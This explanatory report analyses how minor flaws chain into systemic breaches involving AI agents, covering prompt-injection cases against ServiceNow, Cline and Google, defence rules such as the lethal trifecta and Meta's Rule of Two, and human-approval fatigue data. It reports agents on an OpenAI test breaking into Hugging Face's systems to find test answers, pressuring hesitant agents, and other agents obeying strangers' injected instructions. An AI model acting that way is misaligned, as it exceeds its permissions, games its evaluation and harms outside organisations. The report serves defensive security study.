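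The attacks on ServiceNow, Google and Cline do not show amplification of this kind. People planned them, and Costello found the route to BodySnatcher without AI tools. In three of these attacks, the victim's agent increased the harm because it had too much access and obeyed the wrong person. It did not have to search for anything or recover from a refusal.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments, because testers can hold the network constant. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. Both faced the same permissions and defences, so the difference must have come from the models. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by iximiuz Labs, makes a similar distinction about the real intrusion. It is no surprise that flaws can form chains, but the post calls it "way more of a surprise" that agents are already great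 at finding long ones.

### Could a script or a person have done the same?

Many security specialists mainly blame excessive rights and standing credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" at Hugging Face once the agents could run code. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. Elastic also calls the attack path familiar and lists its own existing products that monitor for such behaviour. Because it sells security software, it has an interest in saying that customers can already buy the right tools.

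The table supports this view more consistently than any other. Every case with a known chain depended on a credential that worked for too long or for too many people, or on a permission broader than its purpose required. The Drift thieves used no AI agent, yet they reached far more organisations than the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign or the Hugging Face intrusion.

A factor common to every case cannot explain why the outcomes differed so much. Cline's publishing token and the keys at Hugging Face both stayed valid for too long, but the token led to a prank, while the keys helped agents move through a company's private network. It is also hard to say which link in a chain contributed most when every link was necessary, as at Cline.

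The cases differ in how easily an attacker could have replaced the agent. A short script would have been enough in BodySnatcher, but not in the support ticket attack or the Cline bug tracker case, because an ordinary program that displays tickets does not carry out instructions written in them. In those two cases, companies had given the agents broad rights, but strangers could use those rights only because a language model read the strangers' text.

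At Hugging Face, the agents were the attackers, and a script written in advance could not have replaced them because nobody knew the route and even the software's makers didn't know about some of the flaws. Skilled people could have found the same weaknesses, but more slowly. They might also have had no reason to try, since the agents' only goal was to pass a test.

The results on Zero Energy count against the strong version of the claim. If rights and credentials almost entirely determined whether an attack succeeds, the older model should have got through at least once. Excessive rights determine how far an attacker can go, but the attacker still has to discover them.

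### Were the flaws small to begin with?

Morris and NotPetya are mostly not cases of small flaws becoming systemic failures. Each relied on at least one bug that let a stranger run code, and minor weaknesses then let the program spread to machines that did not have the bug.

The Hugging Face intrusion followed a similar pattern. On 27 July 2026, JFrog published advisories for 13 flaws in its package store, although the agents may not have used them all. It rated eight high, five medium and none critical. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog warned in its release notes that several of the flaws could be critical in combination if a customer had turned on anonymous access, which is off by default. JFrog therefore treated the flaws as more severe in combination, but they were not small individually.

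BodySnatcher, the ServiceNow support ticket and the Google case are the best evidence for the opposite view. In all three, a security team could reasonably have left each weakness for later.

Cline is harder to classify because an agent that runs commands for any stranger sounds like a critical flaw, but this one would have been mostly a nuisance without the shared cache. The first weakness in the Drift theft and the flaws that GTG-1002 exploited are unpublished, so neither case helps settle the question.

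The smaller flaws appear mainly in cases where an agent was already part of the victim's software. This makes sense because such an agent has rights inside the company and may read text from people outside it, so an attacker has fewer barriers to get past. Attackers who started outside, like the agents at OpenAI, needed serious bugs to get in. But four cases of one kind and a few of the other are not enough to establish a rule, and researchers who look for weaknesses in agents will find more cases where the agent was already part of the software.

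Hindsight also biases the answer, because the public catalogue now lists BodySnatcher as a single critical flaw and does not record how minor its parts looked to Costello before he connected them.

### How different was the Morris worm?

On his blog, Bruce Schneier compared the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm, and the comparison holds up in several ways. Nobody steered either attack once it was under way, and neither was meant to destroy anything. Both used ordinary trust between systems to go further than a single bug would have allowed, and both drew attention by using too much computing power.

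The main legal difference is intent. Morris deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to isolate its test. A commenter on Schneier's blog wrote that prosecutors proved intent in Morris's case, but that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the American computer fraud law was not designed to address. No court has tested this view.

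The two attacks had almost opposite weaknesses. The worm could not change its methods, but Morris could not stop it because its copies were running on machines he did not control. The agents could adapt, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have largely ended the attack by stopping them if it had known about it. An agent that could both adapt and copy itself to other organisations' computers would have neither weakness, but none of the nine cases involved such an agent.

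The comparison has become popular. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face intrusion the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). If Joyce meant damage, he is clearly wrong, because NotPetya did far more. The claim is easier to defend if he meant what people learned. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the worm was a lucky accident because it prompted institutions to prepare for malicious attacks, and that people should even welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face for the same reason. This argument would be harder to accept if the agents had deleted the servers instead of looking for test answers.

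### The cases nobody publishes

The nine cases are too few to show a trend. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier et al., 2026) covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides attacks that begin with a malicious prompt into seven possible stages, from getting the prompt in front of a model to doing the final damage. More than half of the attacks went through at least four stages, and none went through more than five. The paper's totals differ slightly between passages, but not enough to change the general pattern.

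Longer attacks became more common. None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, but most of those from 2024 onwards did. About a third of all cases included lateral movement, which is more relevant to systemic failure than the number of stages.

The count is weaker evidence for chains of small flaws than it may appear. One malicious prompt can pass through several stages by exploiting a single flaw. Brodt and colleagues also use "privilege escalation" to mean getting a model to ignore its safety rules, which may not give the attacker any new account or permission. Many entries are researchers' demonstrations, and the set contains only prominent cases.

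This selection affects nearly all the evidence about attack chains. Suppose 10,000 companies have the same small flaw, and it leads to a disaster at five of them. If only those five cases become public, readers will see the flaw end in disaster every time, although the actual rate is one in 2,000. People seldom write up a flaw that causes no further harm, and a researcher who spends a month failing to connect two weaknesses has little to publish.

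Commercial interest adds to the problem. AppOmni reported two of the four attacks in the table that involved agents in a victim's own software, and Varonis reported one. Both firms sell protection for such systems. Their technical findings may still be sound, and the makers of the affected products fixed or changed them afterwards. But AppOmni and Varonis choose where to look and which findings to promote, and they have little reason to announce that a customer's agents were safe.

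Academic surveys have different gaps. Chu acknowledges that the survey's search favours papers from formal venues and excludes most company advisories and hacker conference talks. One person sorted all the papers into categories, and no one else checked the results.

A few sources do include failures. Anthropic reports roughly how many organisations GTG-1002 attacked as well as how many it got into, AISI reports unsuccessful runs, and Wang and colleagues report how many automation files they searched to find the weak ones. None of these figures gives the chance that a small flaw in an ordinary company will become a systemic failure, because Anthropic's cover one group of attackers, AISI's come from a simulation, and Wang and colleagues' count weaknesses that may never lead to harm.

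The published record could also make chains look rarer than they are. Google's and ServiceNow's logs have gaps, so attacks on either company could have gone unnoticed. Victims who notice an attack may keep quiet, as most victims of the Drift theft apparently did.

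## Which limits keep a small flaw small

Security teams have known for decades how to limit the broad permissions and long-lived credentials that attackers chain together. Limits that block a step every time help most against an attacker who can keep trying. A filter that catches 95% of malicious emails would have about a 92% chance of letting through at least one of 50 independent attempts.

### Fewer rights

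Least privilege blocks steps that an agent's task doesn't require. It is harder to apply to agents than to staff, because an agent often runs with the rights of whoever started it, which vary between users. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, thinks agents should have fewer rights than the people they work for, because agents finish tasks in ways that nobody expected when granting the access. An agent may also start a second agent to do part of the work, and nobody may have decided what the second one is allowed to do.

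In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, tested four limits on an agent running on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. Each limit was tested in a different situation, with ten runs before it was added and ten after. In one situation, the task needed only reading and writing files, but the agent also ran commands in four of the ten runs. Limiting it to the file tools stopped this, although it then completed six tasks instead of seven. Removing secrets from the agent's environment cut leaks from ten runs to none, as did checking scripts against a policy before they ran. Filtering malicious instructions out of the files the agent read reduced unsafe runs only from nine to five, and added about 54 minutes of running time.

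The samples are small, so a protection that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures in ten runs. The pattern is still believable, because an agent cannot leak a key it has no access to, whereas a filter has to recognise each new phrasing of an instruction.

Least privilege makes agents less flexible, and flexibility is much of the reason companies buy them. It also fails if the system checks permissions at the wrong time. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the system checks a customer support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can keep using the old approval to reach account functions. The agencies recommend checking every request.

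### Credentials that expire with the task

The same agencies recommend credentials that stop working when the job is finished, so that a stolen one can't be used later. If an attacker steals a credential at a random point in its lifetime and needs a day to use it, one that lasts a year will still work more than 99% of the time, while one that lasts an hour will always have expired. At both Cline and Hugging Face, attackers used credentials long after a one-hour credential would have expired.

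Expiring credentials offer less protection when a thief acts quickly. The intruders at TanStack stole a token while a job was running, and agents at OpenAI shared Hugging Face's production credentials less than half an hour after an agent obtained them. If an agent can request a new credential at any time, so can an intruder who controls it. Companies also have to run the system that issues the credentials, and a long task may stop halfway when its credential expires.

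A short-lived credential still lets its holder do everything it permits until it expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting. The accounting firm could give its mail agent a credential that only allows it to create one account for one new employee, after the personnel department has confirmed the name. A stranger who hijacked the agent could not use that credential to create an administrator account.

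### Separation between systems

Separating agents from one another limits lateral movement. In the support agent scenario, the attacker also reaches the billing and refund agents because they run in the same poorly divided environment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating high-risk agents and controlling each handover between agents. These controls take work to set up and slow down jobs that cross the boundaries. Separate caches, for example, mean downloading the same components several times.

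Separation between systems usually fails at a service they still share. Cline's bug tracker and release job shared a cache, Google's agents shared an environment for running code, and OpenAI's isolated agents shared a package store. Each shared service left a way across an intended boundary. A team could therefore start checking its own boundaries by listing everything that two supposedly separate systems can both write to.

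### Approval by habit

Human approval can stop an agent from creating an account or granting a role, as long as the approver is not the person who made the request. It also slows the agent down and makes it less useful for unattended work. Goel rates it as one of the two most secure limits, but the worst for autonomy and delay.

The best measurement of how well people review an agent's requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

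An automated check, in which software reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support its switch to automated approval. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so people may do better with rare and important decisions. But they may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for requests to create accounts or grant roles.

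A company can keep such requests rare by asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo or affects someone's rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. But the approver may still depend on the agent's own account of the action. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, identifies the risk that an agent's confident explanation can mislead people into approving something dangerous (Tenable, 2025).

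### Logs that name the agent and the person

Logs can shorten the time an intruder keeps access, though they don't remove any step from the attack. They help only if they show both which agent acted and who asked it to. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that many agents inherit the credentials of people or systems, so investigators cannot tell who did what. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the company trusts that agent.

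A log that names the person behind an action helps only if the platform identified that person correctly. In BodySnatcher, such a log would have named the administrator Costello was impersonating. The agencies also warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, that a tool may act outside the area a company monitors, and that an agent with broad rights may be able to delete the evidence. Finally, somebody has to act on what the logs show. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the alert of 27 June 2026 but let the run continue.

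### Two rules for designing an agent

Limits on single permissions can miss a dangerous combination, so one widely cited rule considers everything an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can put an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers filters that catch 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. He advises never combining all three capabilities.

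Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta modelled the rule partly on one for developers of Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that rule, which dates from 2019, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

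#### An office agent with one capability removed

Suppose the accounting firm has an agent that answers questions about invoices. It reads incoming email, looks up clients' records and sends replies. A stranger emails to ask for the complete client list and claims that the manager has agreed. The agent has all three capabilities, so if it believes the claim, it can send the stranger the list.

The firm could let the agent read only email from existing clients. That would block the stranger's message, but it would also block questions from new customers, and an attacker who had broken into a client's mailbox could still get through. If the firm instead took away access to client records, the agent would have no list to send. It could still give out the opening hours but not answer questions about invoices.

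The third option is to let the agent write replies but not send them. The line may still fool the agent, but an employee would see a client list addressed to a stranger. Checking 100 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and the employee may begin to approve them out of habit. The firm could avoid most of this work by letting the agent send a reply without review only if it goes to the address on file for the client whose invoice the agent looked up.

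The two rules differ if the agent cannot send anything but can update suppliers' bank details. The lethal trifecta is incomplete because no data can leave, but a forged email could still lead the agent to redirect the next payment. Meta's rule covers this case because the agent can change records.

#### Where the rules fall short

Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send to outside sites. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was meant for people at higher risk rather than for everyone, and that it disables some functions. Lists of permitted destinations can also include places where an attacker can receive data. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site where anyone can collect incoming data, and Anthropic's office agent,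 Claude Cowork, allowed Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised Meta's rule but objected to its diagram, which labeled an agent "safe" if it could process untrusted input and change things. Such an agent can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers anything that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can make changes only in isolation. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

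Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it requires developers to know which systems are sensitive. Cline's agent read strangers' posts and could run commands, but its job had permission only to read the code and edit bug reports, so a developer could reasonably have counted only two of the three properties. The shared cache gave the agent the third, access to sensitive systems, but anyone who knew that would already have found most of the chain.

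Teams of agents cause a similar problem. In the support ticket attack on ServiceNow, the first agent could read tickets and the second could change them. A reviewer who counted each agent's properties separately might have judged both fairly safe, but together the agents had all three properties.

Neither rule would have prevented BodySnatcher, where the platform treated the attacker as an administrator. Nor would either have restrained OpenAI's agents, which needed no malicious text to attack Hugging Face. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and says it supplements least privilege.

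#### Has prompt injection become less of a problem?

These rules are necessary because models don't reliably ignore malicious instructions. In October 2025, 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. According to Willison, most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers could adapt their methods to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them. Participants in a 500-person online contest defeated all 12.

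Newer models do much better. In Anthropic's August 2026 evaluation, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models protected by the automated check, and none succeeded. Without the check, only 0.09% of attempts on the same models succeeded, so most of the improvement came from the models. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the newer ones, the same weakness in testing that made the 12 earlier defences look strong.

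An Anthropic employee suggested that the company's post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wants more independent evidence. He doubts that any automated check would catch a software package whose instructions make installing a second, malicious package look like a normal part of testing. Anthropic's strengthened check still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had designed to defeat it. For an agent that reads public posts and can publish software, removing a capability is still safer than relying on the model.

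### What official guidance and OWASP expect to spread

OWASP's list of the ten main risks from agents, which more than 100 experts and practitioners helped write (OWASP, 2025), includes cascading failures. Fainstein, in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, quotes OWASP's definition of a cascading failure as a single fault that "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault may be a malicious input, a corrupted tool or something an agent made up. Two agents that use each other's output can keep reinforcing the same error. To limit such failures, OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Least agency goes further than least privilege, because an agent with few rights can still do damage if nobody limits how long it runs.

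The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major problems. They say analysing components one at a time is not enough, and recommend methods safety engineers use to study how a whole system can fail. In August 2026, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to keep a person reviewing their actions.

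This guidance reflects expert judgement, and most of its examples are invented. It focuses heavily on false information passing between agents, but the failures in the nine cases spread mainly through access. A stolen token or a poisoned update works on the next system even if no agent there accepts false information. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to the cascade OWASP describes, since agents copied each other's methods and pressured those that hesitated, but it also needed stolen credentials.

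### Ranking flaws by how easily they combine

In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) proposes that companies deciding which flaws to fix first consider "chainability", or how easily a flaw combines with others, as well as severity, whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can reach the affected machines. His example is Copy Fail, a 2026 Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user of a machine become its administrator. The flaw is very useful to an attacker who has already stolen a password or got a program into a build system, but useless to someone on the internet without such access.

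The idea addresses a real gap in severity scores, but Koch gives no formula for it. Copy Fail is also an easy case, because the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had already rated it high. A company that relied on severity alone would probably have fixed it fairly soon. The proposal would be more valuable for a flaw like the loose account linking at ServiceNow, which Costello considered a minor risk until he found the route to the agents. But nobody could have rated that flaw's chainability correctly without knowing about the route.

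No team can check every possible combination of flaws, but it could record what each flaw requires and what it gives an attacker, as in attack graphs. A team with 100 flaws would then write 100 descriptions instead of checking 9,900 ordered pairs, and a computer could search for flaws that give an attacker what another flaw requires. At an hour per description, the writing would take about two and a half working weeks, or much less if a language model wrote the first drafts.

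Such a list would still leave out ordinary permissions and shared services, which supplied most of the links in the nine cases. It could also flag too many flaws, because almost any flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's can follow almost any flaw that gives an attacker an account. If half of a company's flaws rank as highly chainable, the ranking doesn't help the company decide which to fix first.

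Whether two flaws connect depends on each customer's settings, so a software maker cannot calculate one score for everyone. A company can test its own connections by having an agent search for a route to its most important systems, as AISI did in its staging cloud. The search can include permissions as well as flaws, though it may miss a route. If it finds one that works, the company can see which links it could close.
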